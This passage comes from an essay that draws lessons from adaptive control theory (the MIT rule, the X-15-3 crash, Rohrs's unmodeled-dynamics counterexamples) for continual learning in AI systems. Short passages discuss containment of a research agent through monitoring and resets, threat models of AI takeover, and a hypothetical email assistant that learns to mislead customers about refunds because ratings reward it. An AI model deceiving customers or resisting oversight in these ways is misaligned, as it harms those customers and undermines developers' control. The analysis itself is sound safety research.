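The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. Ignoring constants, the formula allows the agent to ask questions on about 3% of a million steps when one number describes a situation, 53% when ten do and 93% when a hundred do. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

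The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, so in effect it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In CoinRun, the agent would have to recognize a moved coin as unfamiliar on a screen that otherwise looks like thousands it has seen. This is a narrower requirement than having the right goal everywhere, but the agent must meet it before the first dangerous decision. In unfamiliar situations, the mentor protects against errors by stepping in before the agent acts, while learning mainly reduces how often the agent needs the mentor.

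### The price of starting with no working controller

Control engineers face a version of this problem whenever the system they control can break. A proof that the signals in the control loop stay bounded may not establish how large the bound is. The control theorist Brian Anderson, who surveyed the field's failures in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), remarked that a guarantee of bounded signals is still compatible with a million amperes in a small motor. The motor would burn out before the controller learned anything useful. In 1967, an X-15 with an adaptive controller broke up in flight.

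Many learning methods in control avoid the issue by assuming a *stabilizing controller* to start from, one that performs imperfectly but keeps the plant's state within limits. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, asked what learning costs without one. Their plant follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where x is the state, u the control input and w a disturbance. The learner doesn't know the matrices A and B, and it gets a single uninterrupted run.

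One efficient control algorithm has regret of at most 2^(O(ℒ log ℒ)) plus a term that grows like T^(2/3), where ℒ measures the size of the system and T is the number of steps. The algorithm first applies very large inputs to the plant (the system being controlled) to learn how it responds. It then computes a stabilizing controller and brings the state back down before it starts to optimize. The exponential term does not grow with T, so the average regret per step still goes to zero. By this measure the algorithm learns successfully, even if its first phase would destroy any real plant.

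Chen and Hazan also proved that an exponential start-up cost is unavoidable in the worst case. For any learning algorithm, some controllable system makes its regret at least 2^(Ω(ℒ)), even with no disturbances. To show this, they fill A with random numbers and let the controller push on every part of the state directly. Someone who knew A could cancel the motion in one step. The algorithm can learn A only from how the state moves, and at each step part of the motion is in a direction not yet observed. With high probability, the squared size of that part at least doubles at each step. In a system with 800 dimensions, the squared size reaches about 6 × 10²⁹ within 100 steps.

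The difficulty varies greatly between systems. According to *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022), the amount of data needed can grow exponentially when the inputs directly affect only a few parts of the state and reach the rest through them. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that may be easy to identify from data but take exponentially many samples to stabilize. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) proposes learning to control only the unstable patterns, which can keep the state from growing exponentially with the system's full dimension.

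These results concern plants that become unstable without control, and many AI deployments aren't like that. If an email assistant does nothing, the shop's emails pile up. Where the comparison holds, it supports the lower-bar reading of "substitute". The controller doesn't have to be good at the start, but it must keep the plant intact while it learns.

### Whether the stakes can stay low

Buhl and colleagues argue that their proposed deployment is low-stakes for several reasons. The research agent works in an offline data centre and can influence the world only through what it does there or the paper it sends out. A second copy of the model answers developers' questions in conversations that the company monitors. It can't run code, so it can influence the world only by persuading people. Regular resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate. The questions exclude value judgements,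 and Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

This is a plausible way to keep both the stakes and the delay small. The weakest point is probably the paper, since developers will still have read it after the data centre is reset. If they build a false result into the training of their next model, the error is no longer confined to the low-stakes setting. The limit on capability also means someone would have to make the argument again for each stronger system.

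Staged release applies the same idea more widely. A developer starts with a few users and permissions, corrects errors, and then expands. Critics argue that however many stages there are, one of them has to work the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online resources, quoted by a commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they divide AI development into "Before" and "After" the point when an AI is powerful enough to kill its developers or resist being aligned. They argue that developers must align the AI before that point, and that the alignment must carry over to the conditions after it.

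The essay disputes that there is a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and says that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest one. It also criticizes the book for describing accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft without mentioning the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

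Spaceflight also provides an example for the one-shot view. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay defending that view, describes the Mars Observer probe, which cost 813 million dollars and flew for 330 days before contact was lost three days short of Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve and built up unnoticed in the feed lines for months, then exploded when the engine restarted for a course correction. The comparison between alignment and steering a rocket assumes that the thrusters work when needed, but here the attempt to correct course probably destroyed the spacecraft.

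Both sides can agree that weaker systems will fail in recoverable ways, but they disagree about how much we can learn from those failures about stronger systems. The commenter who quotes the book accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected more powerful rivals later, and that this would serve as a warning. But they think a position from which an AI could take over with 95% confidence would still be a significantly new environment. If so, good behaviour at earlier stages is weak evidence about what the AI would do there. Smaller stages help to the extent that each one resembles the next. When a stage gives the system a new opportunity to do something that can't be undone, the system has to decide correctly the first time, before it can get any feedback on that decision.

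## Adapting too fast: the MIT rule and the X-15 crash

In the calculations so far, faster correction either reduced the risk or did no harm. But control engineers discovered early that it can also cause failures. A controller that changes its parameters too quickly can make a well-behaved plant unstable, even if no single error does much damage.

### Three time scales

Anderson explains that an adaptive loop has three speeds: how fast the plant responds to its controls, how fast the controller learns better parameters, and how fast the plant itself changes. Learning must be faster than the changes in the plant, or the parameters will always be out of date. It must also be slower than the plant's response, or the controller will evaluate each new setting using results that mostly reflect the old one.

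If a car takes about five seconds to reach a new speed, a cruise control that retunes itself every half second will make several more adjustments before the first has taken full effect, even though the first may have been enough. One that retunes once a day will not adjust for a newly hitched trailer until the trip is over. A good learning speed lies between the two, but none exists if the system being controlled changes about as fast as it responds to adjustments.

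For the AI system that answers a shop's email, the customers are part of the plant. Suppose a bad answer about refunds takes two weeks to show up in complaints, and the shop changes its products every three months. Large daily updates would keep correcting a problem that the first one had already fixed, because complaints about earlier answers would still be arriving. Yearly updates would also fail, because they would be about products the shop no longer sells.

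### Gradient descent on one unknown number

The *MIT rule*, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for aircraft in the late 1950s, shows what happens when learning is too fast. In the simplest case, the engineer knows everything about the plant except one number, kp, which sets how strongly it responds. A simulated *reference model* has the same dynamics but responds with the desired strength, km. The model receives the reference signal r directly, while the controller multiplies r by an adjustable number, kc, before passing it to the plant. The plant's output matches the model's when kc × kp = km.

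Call the plant's output yp and the model's output ym, so the error is e = yp − ym. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes kc at the rate

dkc/dt = −γ × e × ∂e/∂kc,

where γ is a step size. A small increase in kc raises the plant's output by kp times its basic response to r. The model's output is km times that same response, so ∂e/∂kc = (kp/km) × ym. The engineer doesn't know kp, but it is constant, and if its sign is known it can become part of the step size. This leaves the MIT rule:

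dkc/dt = −g × e × ym.

When the output is positive, kc falls if the output is too high and rises if it is too low. The number g is the adaptation gain. The derivation's one approximation is to treat kc as constant when calculating its effect on the error. This is reasonable while kc changes slowly compared with the plant.

To see what happens otherwise, hold the reference signal at a constant value R and give the plant and the model the dynamics 1/(s² + as + b). This is engineers' notation for a system that behaves like a weight on a spring, where a is the damping and b is the stiffness. The model is therefore exactly right. Once its output has settled at km × R/b, two equations describe the loop, with each prime mark standing for one rate of change:

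yp″ + a yp′ + b yp = kp × kc × R

kc′ = −g × ym × (yp − ym).

Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

yp‴ + a yp″ + b yp′ + (g × kp × R × ym) yp = constant.

A standard test for equations of this form, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, says that the loop becomes unstable when the number in brackets exceeds a × b. If b = 1, then ym settles at km × R, and the condition for instability is

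g × km × kp × R² > ab.

Phase lag explains the result. A plant of this kind has one frequency at which its output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle. The rule adds another quarter-cycle of lag because kc accumulates past errors, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way. Below the limit, the correction is too weak to sustain the swing, and above the limit, each swing is larger than the last.

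Let a = 2, b = 1 and km = kp = 1. The loop is then stable only while g × R² is below 2, so with R = 1, an adaptation gain of g = 1.9 is just inside the limit. Disturbances produce swings with a period of about six seconds that fade by about 1% per second. If the reference signal doubles to R = 2, the limit on g drops from 2 to 0.5. At g = 1.9, the swings now double in size about every two seconds, even though the plant hasn't changed and the model still describes it perfectly.

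A much smaller g helps only up to a point. With g = 0.1, the loop stays stable until R reaches about 4.5. But the speed of learning also depends on R², so kc takes about 10 seconds to make most of its correction when R = 1, and about 17 minutes when R = 0.1. No single value of g gives both fast learning for weak signals and stability for strong ones, and the designer does not set the strength of the signals.

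The same arithmetic applies in ordinary machine learning. Suppose a program fits y = wx by gradient descent with learning rate η. Each update on an input x multiplies the error in w by 1 − ηx², so the error grows if ηx² exceeds 2. Doubling the input therefore cuts the highest safe rate to a quarter. Developers usually reduce this problem by rescaling inputs and capping the size of updates. Control engineers later adopted similar measures in designs with stability proofs.

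In a deployed system, the volume of feedback could have a similar effect. If a hundred customers report the same mistake and the developer makes one update per report, the total correction is about a hundred times larger than needed. A learning rate tested in a quiet week may therefore be too high in a busy one.

### A controller that ran at the edge of instability

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at 45,000 feet, and on its highest flights it climbed above most of the atmosphere before gliding back to land. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in thin air, but in dense air a small movement of them could turn the plane sharply. A controller's gain is how far it moves the surfaces in response to a given error, so a good controller for the X-15 needed a high gain at altitude and a low one further down.

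Two of the three X-15s used gains that the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which set the gain without measuring the air. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A filter picked out movement at the expected frequency of this oscillation, and a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference level. Motors turned the gain down if the oscillation was too large and up if it was too small. In principle, the plane always flew with the highest stable gain.

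The MH-96 worked well for years. In 65 flights from December 1961, only two lasting faults affected its performance, and the pilots noticed just one of them. Its designers hadn't needed to know the plane's aerodynamics accurately. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in most phases of flight and better in thin air. During the return to the atmosphere, it damped out most of the unwanted motion before the air loads built up. One pilot wrote that it left him time for "sightseeing". When engineers changed the aerodynamics in a simulator until the plane was impossible to fly unaided, the MH-96 still made it manageable.

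However, test pilot Milton Thompson and engineer James Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the gain was usually wrong, though this rarely mattered. Turbulence, vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all produced some signal at the frequency the filter let through. The circuit registered this as oscillation and turned the gain down unnecessarily. Large, slow signals overloaded the electronics and hid the real oscillation, so the gain kept rising past the point of stability.

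NASA describes two flights on which this second error briefly left the plane uncontrollable in roll. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up their full range of movement and leave none for roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams, who had flown the X-15 six times before, piloted the X-15-3 on its last flight. The times below come from Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, and most of the altitudes come from NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams*. The sources' altitudes differ by a few thousand feet.

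| Time | Altitude in feet | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | 45,000 | The B-52 releases the plane |
| 10:31:07 | about 90,000 | An electrical disturbance begins |
| 10:31:40 | still climbing | Adams starts rocking the wings for an experiment, and the heading begins to drift |
| 10:32:51 | about 266,000 | The plane passes its highest point |
| 10:34:01 | about 230,000 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | about 118,000 | The plane comes out of the spin, upside down in a steep dive |
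| 10:34:37 | still diving | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | 60,000 to 65,000 | The plane breaks up, killing Adams |

The disturbance came from a motor in an experiment on the right wingtip. NASA (2015) reports that the experiment had flown on the X-15 before, at lower altitudes, without trouble. In thinner air, the motor's high-voltage parts began to arc, and the noise spread into the plane's other systems. The disturbance lasted almost three minutes.

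Noise in the gain circuit repeatedly pushed the gain down and slowed its return. In dense air this would hardly have mattered, because the plane handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steer the plane where the air is too thin for its tail to work. The rockets came on when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and went off when it fell below 60%. The noise kept them off for most of the time the plane was above the atmosphere.

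Adams had no light or dial showing this. Thompson and Welsh found that the rockets happened to come back on just before each scheduled manoeuvre, so the plane responded when he tested it. Ground controllers could not see the plane's heading, and they told Adams he was in "real good shape" about 35 seconds before he reported the spin.

Near the top of the climb, the plane was pointing 15 degrees off course. Adams then switched to a second stick that worked the rockets directly. He apparently misread an instrument that could show two different sets of readings, and he turned the plane further off course. The automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. Once the plane was flying sideways, it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

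During the spin, the gain error reversed. Adams's large control movements and the plane's fast rotation hid the oscillation that would normally have reduced the gain, so all the gains rose to their maximum. A safety circuit also switched off the damping of the plane's sideways rotation. The circuit was designed to detect a failed sensor, but any reading above 20 degrees per second triggered it, even an accurate one like this.

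The plane recovered from the spin, and according to the biography Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. But the plane descended from 118,000 to 65,000 feet in about 24 seconds, and air density increases more than tenfold over that range. The gain should have dropped sharply, but it stayed too high.

The tail surfaces began swinging through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a full cycle about every one and a half seconds. Engineers call this a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size, in this case because the surfaces could not move any faster. The oscillation used all of the tail's available speed, so Adams had lost effective control of both pitch and roll. The forces on the plane built up to more than 15 times gravity vertically and 8 times sideways, and it broke apart 17 seconds after the limit cycle began.

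### The dispute over the cause

In the usual account, the pilot got into the spin and the adaptive controller then destroyed the plane. The biography of Adams follows this version. It reports the accident board's conclusion that distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo led him to let the plane drift, and it says the MH-96 caused the breakup. But some of its details may be unreliable, since it puts the breakup 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, while the detailed timeline gives 4 minutes and 47 seconds.

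Thompson and Welsh divided the responsibility differently, between the aircraft's hardware and its MH-96 controller. They thought that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this failure. The MH-96 had worked as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. Thompson and Welsh still faulted it, because a self-adjusting controller was supposed to cope with the practical limits of a real aircraft.

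Forty years later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight in a computer simulation, described in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They modeled the plane and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated plane drifted off course, paused at about 15 degrees, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

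They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which survived the same failure. From this they concluded that the X-15 would have completed every flight safely with such a controller.

That conclusion is too strong. The team wrote that recorded flight data were not available and relied on a transcript of the radio calls, although Thompson and Welsh had published graphs of the plane's motion and gain. In those graphs, the disturbance lowers the gain and keeps switching off the rockets, which is very different from damage to one side of the tail. The simulation shows that a large control failure could have brought down a plane with this kind of controller. It gives little evidence about how a modern controller would have handled the actual failures, which included a misleading cockpit display.

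Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) make the claim more cautiously in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asking how the interaction between the plane and its controller might have led to the crash.

NASA re-examined the crash to learn lessons for new spacecraft. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) linked the crash to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that also affected the pilot's decisions. Members of the group published on the crash again in the *Journal of Aircraft* in 2017.

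Barshi and colleagues shift much of the blame away from Adams. They conclude that the arcing motor started the chain of events, that Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted, and that he very probably could not have recognized the problem. They found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. Managers had not required anyone to test the motor in thin air. Ground controllers could very likely have saved the plane by ending the mission when the first warnings appeared.

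In their revised account, Barshi and colleagues still attribute the structural failure to the oscillation that the MH-96 controller produced. Engineers had known that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. The oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the controller off when he took manual control of the rockets. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, told NASA that people had considered the oscillation harmless on its own, and that it caused an accident because other failures occurred at the same time.

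All sides accept that the gain was too high in the final dive, but they disagree about what put the plane into it. The later NASA work is more convincing on this point than the 2008 simulation, because it uses data from the flight itself and accounts for the rockets that failed to respond.

### How far the case generalizes

The crash is weak evidence about learning algorithms in general. The MH-96 adjusted a few gains with a simple heuristic, "raise the gain until the controls shake". It did not learn a model of the plane and, unlike the MIT rule, it did not use gradient descent to reduce a measured error. One accident with so many causes also can't show how often adaptive controllers fail.

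In the dive, the air changed faster than the MH-96's gain did, so the loop broke the other requirement on learning speed by adapting too slowly, not too fast. Faster motors alone might not have helped, since the circuit was measuring the wrong thing. Noise looked like instability on the way up, and large movements hid real instability on the way down. Both times, the controller responded to its measurement as designed and moved the gain in the wrong direction.

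An AI system that developers update from user ratings could fail in the same way. If many spam reports look like a real problem, updates will change behaviour that was fine. If an emergency obscures the complaints that would have revealed an error, the updates may stop or make the error worse. The X-15 case is a reason to test for this failure, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

Designers had tied the steering rockets to the gain, so a gain error that was harmless in itself switched off a system the plane needed. An update to a model can have similar side effects when other software relies on the model's outputs or confidence scores.

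Because the fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond six times the speed of sound, Thompson and Welsh concluded that a designer should first ask whether an adaptive controller offers enough to justify its added complexity. NASA later combined fixed-gain and adaptive control for its Space Launch System rocket. Engineers designed the fixed-gain controller to work on its own, then added an adaptive part for extra protection. The adaptive part increases the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended motion and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, engineers tested the software on an F/A-18 jet through more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

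## Unmodeled dynamics: Rohrs's counterexample

With an accurate model, the MIT rule is stable if the adaptation gain is low enough. That stops being true when the plant has *unmodeled dynamics*, meaning behaviour that the model omits. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, and three colleagues started a long argument about this. They showed in simulation that adaptive controllers that theorists had proved stable failed when the plant had some unmodeled dynamics.

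### Averaging the corrections

When learning is slow, a parameter hardly changes during one cycle of the signals. Many of the corrections within a cycle cancel out, and only their average moves the parameter over time. Engineers can therefore treat the parameter as constant for one cycle and use the average correction over that cycle as the parameter's rate of change. Theorems justify this method, called averaging, for low adaptation gains, and Åström (1989) writes in *Adaptive Control* that it often works well for high ones too.

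Suppose a plant repeats its input one second late, and the engineer's model has no delay. Let kp = km = 1, so that kc = 1 is the right setting for slow signals. If the reference signal is sin ωt, the MIT rule becomes

dkc/dt = −g × [kc × sin ω(t − 1) − sin ωt] × sin ωt.

Over a full cycle, the square of sin ωt averages 1/2, and the product of sin ω(t − 1) and sin ωt averages (cos ω)/2. On average, then,

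dkc/dt = (g/2) × (1 − kc × cos ω).

The resting value of kc is 1/cos ω. The average correction is −(g/2) × cos ω times kc's deviation from that value.

The gap closes at ω = 1, where a cycle takes 6.3 seconds and cos ω is 0.54, but it widens at ω = 3, where a cycle takes 2.1 seconds and cos ω is −0.99. At ω = 3 the delay is almost half a cycle, so the plant's output is low when the model's is high. The rule then raises kc, which pushes the plant's output even lower.

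Slower learning slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it. The gap doubles every 14 seconds with g = 0.1 and every 23 minutes with g = 0.001. The gain g multiplies the whole correction, so no positive value of g can change the correction's sign.

Adaptation increases the error even in the stable case. At ω = 1, kc settles at 1.85, where the mean squared error is 1.21, compared with 0.46 if kc had stayed at 1.

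According to Åström, the MIT rule has a stable resting point for a sine-wave reference if the plant and the model differ in phase by at most 90 degrees. A one-second delay produces a 90-degree difference at ω = 1.57 rad/s. Åström also examined a second rule, derived from stability theory, which multiplies the error by the reference signal instead of the model's output. With a perfect model, this rule is stable at any adaptation gain, so it looks better than the MIT rule.

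He then compared the two rules on a plant with a small extra lag that the model lacked. The lag violated the assumption behind the rival rule's stronger guarantee, and that rule did much worse than the MIT rule. The correct setting was 1. At ω = 3.9, the MIT rule settled at 1.06 and the rival rule at 21.5. At ω = 4.1, the MIT rule settled at 1.07 and the rival rule was unstable.

Most reference signals mix several frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) proved in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* that, roughly, slow learning is stable if the signal has more weighted energy at frequencies where the correction has the right sign than where it has the wrong sign. In the delay example, a swing of size A at ω = 1 and another of size B at ω = 3 give an average correction proportional to 0.54A² − 0.99B², so learning is stable only while B is less than about 74% of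 A. The same rule, plant and adaptation gain can therefore work with one set of signals and fail with another.

### The simulations

By 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers remain stable from any starting point. Their proofs assumed the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, its number of poles minus its number of zeros. (A zero is an input pattern that the plant blocks.) The relative degree determines how much lag the plant adds at very high frequencies. When it is one, the designer can choose a reference model whose lag never exceeds 90 degrees, so the average correction has the right sign at every frequency.

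In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected that nobody knows the relative degree of a physical plant. Every plant has some fast behaviour that its model leaves out, and engineers can't completely isolate the plant from disturbances such as 60 Hz mains hum.

In their main example, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1). The actual plant is

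2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor has no effect on steady inputs, and its response dies out about 15 times as fast as the main part's. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller computes the plant's input as kr × r + ky × y, where r is the reference signal and y is the measured output, and adjusts both gains. If the designer were right about the plant, kr = 1.5 and ky = −1 would match the model exactly. The simulations started nearby, at kr = 1.14 and ky = −0.65, with an adaptation gain of 1. A controller fixed at those starting values would have been stable, since the feedback loop with the full plant becomes unstable only when ky falls below about −17.

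| Reference signal | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8.0t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8.0t | Output settles, ky drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3.0 | Output settles, ky drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second, the loop with its starting settings lags by 180 degrees. The update multiplies the error by a signal such as r or y and adds up the results over time. The controller then multiplies this total by the same signal to set the plant's input. When the error and the signal oscillate at the same frequency, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the total keeps growing and the controller responds increasingly strongly at that frequency. With 180 degrees of lag, the response reinforces the error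 that caused it, and once the gain around the loop exceeds 1, the oscillations grow very quickly. In the first run, this happened while kr and ky still had values that would have been stable in a fixed controller.

At 8.0 radians per second, the lag starts at 133 degrees, which is above the 90-degree limit for adjusting a single gain, but the lag changes with ky. With ky near −5.1 and kr near 1.3, the loop matches the model at this frequency, and its lag is only 69 degrees. These settings are well inside the stable range, so the controller can safely settle on them. At 16.1 radians per second, the only settings that match the model have kr near zero and ky near −17, at the edge of instability. This difference probably explains why one run succeeded and the other failed.

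### Drift under a steady disturbance

A stable fixed linear controller stays stable when a disturbance enters the loop. The last two runs show that an adaptive controller may become unstable, and the run with a constant disturbance is simple enough to work out by hand.

The reference signal is zero, so the model's output is also zero and the error equals the measured output y. The update for ky is then

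dky/dt = −y × y = −y².

A square is never negative, so ky can only fall. For a constant disturbance d, the measured output quickly settles near

y = d/(1 − 2ky),

where the 2 is the plant's strength for steady inputs. Putting the two equations together for d = 3 gives these approximate values:

| Time in seconds | ky | Measured output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.65 | 1.30 |
| 100 | −8.3 | 0.17 |
| 400 | −13.4 | 0.11 |
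| 800 | −17.0 | 0.09 |

The error shrinks by a factor of 15 while ky moves toward the point where the loop fails. An engineer watching only the error would conclude that the controller was getting better. Rohrs and colleagues plotted a simulation over 1,120 seconds that followed the same course, with a long quiet period before the instability.

In this calculation, ky takes about 7,200/d² seconds to reach −17. Halving the disturbance therefore makes the controller last four times as long, 3,200 seconds instead of 800. Rohrs and colleagues give the same inverse-square law for the part of the disturbance that remains in the output.

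An oscillating disturbance causes drift in much the same way, because it appears both in the error and in the measured output that multiplies the error. Their product again contains a squared term that doesn't average to zero. With constant reference signals, drift occurred at every disturbance frequency tested. In another test, the plant's extra dynamics were slower and less damped, and the disturbance was one-fifth as large. The drift was slower, but this loop becomes unstable when ky reaches about −4.4 instead of −17, so the controller failed after roughly the same time.

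Annaswamy and Fradkov compare this drift to *wind-up*, a familiar problem in controllers that add up past errors. If an error never goes away, the total grows without limit.

### The argument over what the failures meant

Rohrs's conclusion became milder as he and his colleagues revised the work. In his thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, Rohrs (1982) concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms he had studied, because instability would set in with high probability. The 1983 report corrected simulation errors that two other researchers had found in the earlier work, but repeated this conclusion. In the journal version, which has the same title as the report, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) wrote that instability was likely when the plant had unmodeled dynamics, but they accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee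 stability in some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller.

In *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982) found similar evidence by simulating a different plant with a small unmodeled lag. Their controller kept the error bounded when the reference signal was 3 sin 2t. It failed when they raised the frequency from 2 to 10 radians per second, and also when they kept the frequency at 2 and made the signal five times as large.

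The journal printed a commentary by Åström after the 1985 paper. He accepted the simulations but thought that the explanation missed part of the problem, because a constant reference signal contains too little information to determine two parameters. In Rohrs's example, the plant follows a constant reference perfectly whenever

kr = 0.5 − ky.

The settings ky = −1 and kr = 1.5 satisfy this equation, and so do ky = −10 and kr = 10.5. The tracking error is the same for both, so even a small disturbance can push the parameters along the line until the loop becomes unstable. Åström argued that a sine-wave reference would prevent this if it was slow enough to avoid the unmodeled dynamics and large enough to outweigh the noise. Engineers call a signal *persistently exciting* if it is varied enough to reveal every parameter. Following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström suggested that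 engineers can add variation or switch the learning off when the signals are not informative enough.

Anderson later pointed out that the relative-degree assumption was sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a controller that violates it loses the proof but may still be stable. Adaptive controllers were already working on real plants. He attributed the failures in Rohrs's examples to reference signals that were not informative enough, or that excited the plant at frequencies the model did not cover.

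Rohrs and colleagues agreed that a sufficiently informative signal can make an adaptive loop stable, but warned that the loop might tolerate only very small modelling errors and disturbances. The signal also has to be informative at low frequencies, since the high-frequency input that destabilized their controller counted as informative by the usual measure. Designers can choose the reference signal, within limits, but not the disturbances. Kokotovic and colleagues showed that parameters can drift even with a persistently exciting signal and an extremely low adaptation gain, which supports the warning.

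The two sides then wrote a paper together, *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). It showed that an adaptive controller can be robust if it samples the plant slowly enough to stay below the frequencies where the model becomes unreliable. Many, perhaps all, of the successful applications sampled slowly, which explains why those controllers worked even though the simulations were correct.

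The practical record is good, but it is limited evidence for continual learning because it includes controllers with automatic tuning, which may set their parameters once and then keep them fixed. Åström estimated in 1989 that more than 100,000 industrial control loops, a small fraction of the total, used adaptation or automatic tuning. He remarked that automatic tuning was often enough without true adaptation. Most adaptive controllers also required users to choose more than three settings, which took a reasonable knowledge of the plant.

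### What survives of the claim

The strongest version of Rohrs's claim, that failure was highly probable in practice, has not held up. A few simulations could not show this, and engineers later found ways to prevent the failure. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that for a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes Rohrs's, every signal stays bounded for any reference signal when the controller keeps its parameter within preset limits.

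The more modest claim, that the original proofs did not protect real plants, is now standard. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) states that unmodeled dynamics or certain disturbances can make direct adaptive schemes unstable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the same warning about drift and adds that a learned model's low prediction error does not make the loop stable. According to *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026), unmodeled dynamics are still far harder to handle than uncertainty about fixed quantities because they form their own feedback loops with the plant.

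Modern guarantees usually assume a limit on how much the model leaves out. One of Li's theorems, for example, holds only while the plant's unmodeled behaviour stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may represent the plant more accurately, but Li notes that it can also lower the threshold, so a better fit doesn't necessarily make the loop more robust.

### Training signals with the wrong sign

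Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) show in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* that adaptive control and machine learning both adjust parameters by a form of gradient descent on an observed error. By analogy, feedback that improves an AI system on average in familiar situations may make it worse in others.

Suppose the shop's email assistant learns from customer ratings. On routine questions, customers prefer accurate answers, so the ratings push the assistant towards accuracy. But when a customer isn't entitled to a refund, a vague promise may get a better rating than the truth. If 95% of ratings come from routine questions, parameters that affect every answer will get mostly good corrections, while those that matter only for refused refunds will get mostly bad ones. The average rating may keep rising as the assistant learns to mislead customers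 who aren't entitled to refunds. A lower learning rate would give the shop more time to notice, but the updates would still push in the wrong direction.

The analogy is limited because the cause in Rohrs's first run was lag, whereas in the email example it is the customers' judgement. Gaudio and colleagues distinguish problems in which the error depends directly on the current parameters from those in which a plant's dynamics come between the parameters and the error. Ordinary training on scored answers is the first kind, so phase lag can't reverse its corrections. A deployed system is closer to the second kind if its feedback arrives weeks later, from people who have already reacted to its earlier answers. Even then, the control theorems don't automatically apply, because most assume a linear plant and a few parameters.

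Drift may also be less severe in an AI system. In the run with a constant disturbance, every update moved ky in the same direction, and nothing counteracted it. But if raters slightly prefer long answers, a model's answers may grow longer only until the raters lose patience. However, AI developers can't calculate where the feedback has the wrong sign, as engineers can from a plant's frequency response. They have to find those situations by checking individual cases, including kinds that rarely appear in the ratings.

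## Bursting: sudden failure after long good behaviour

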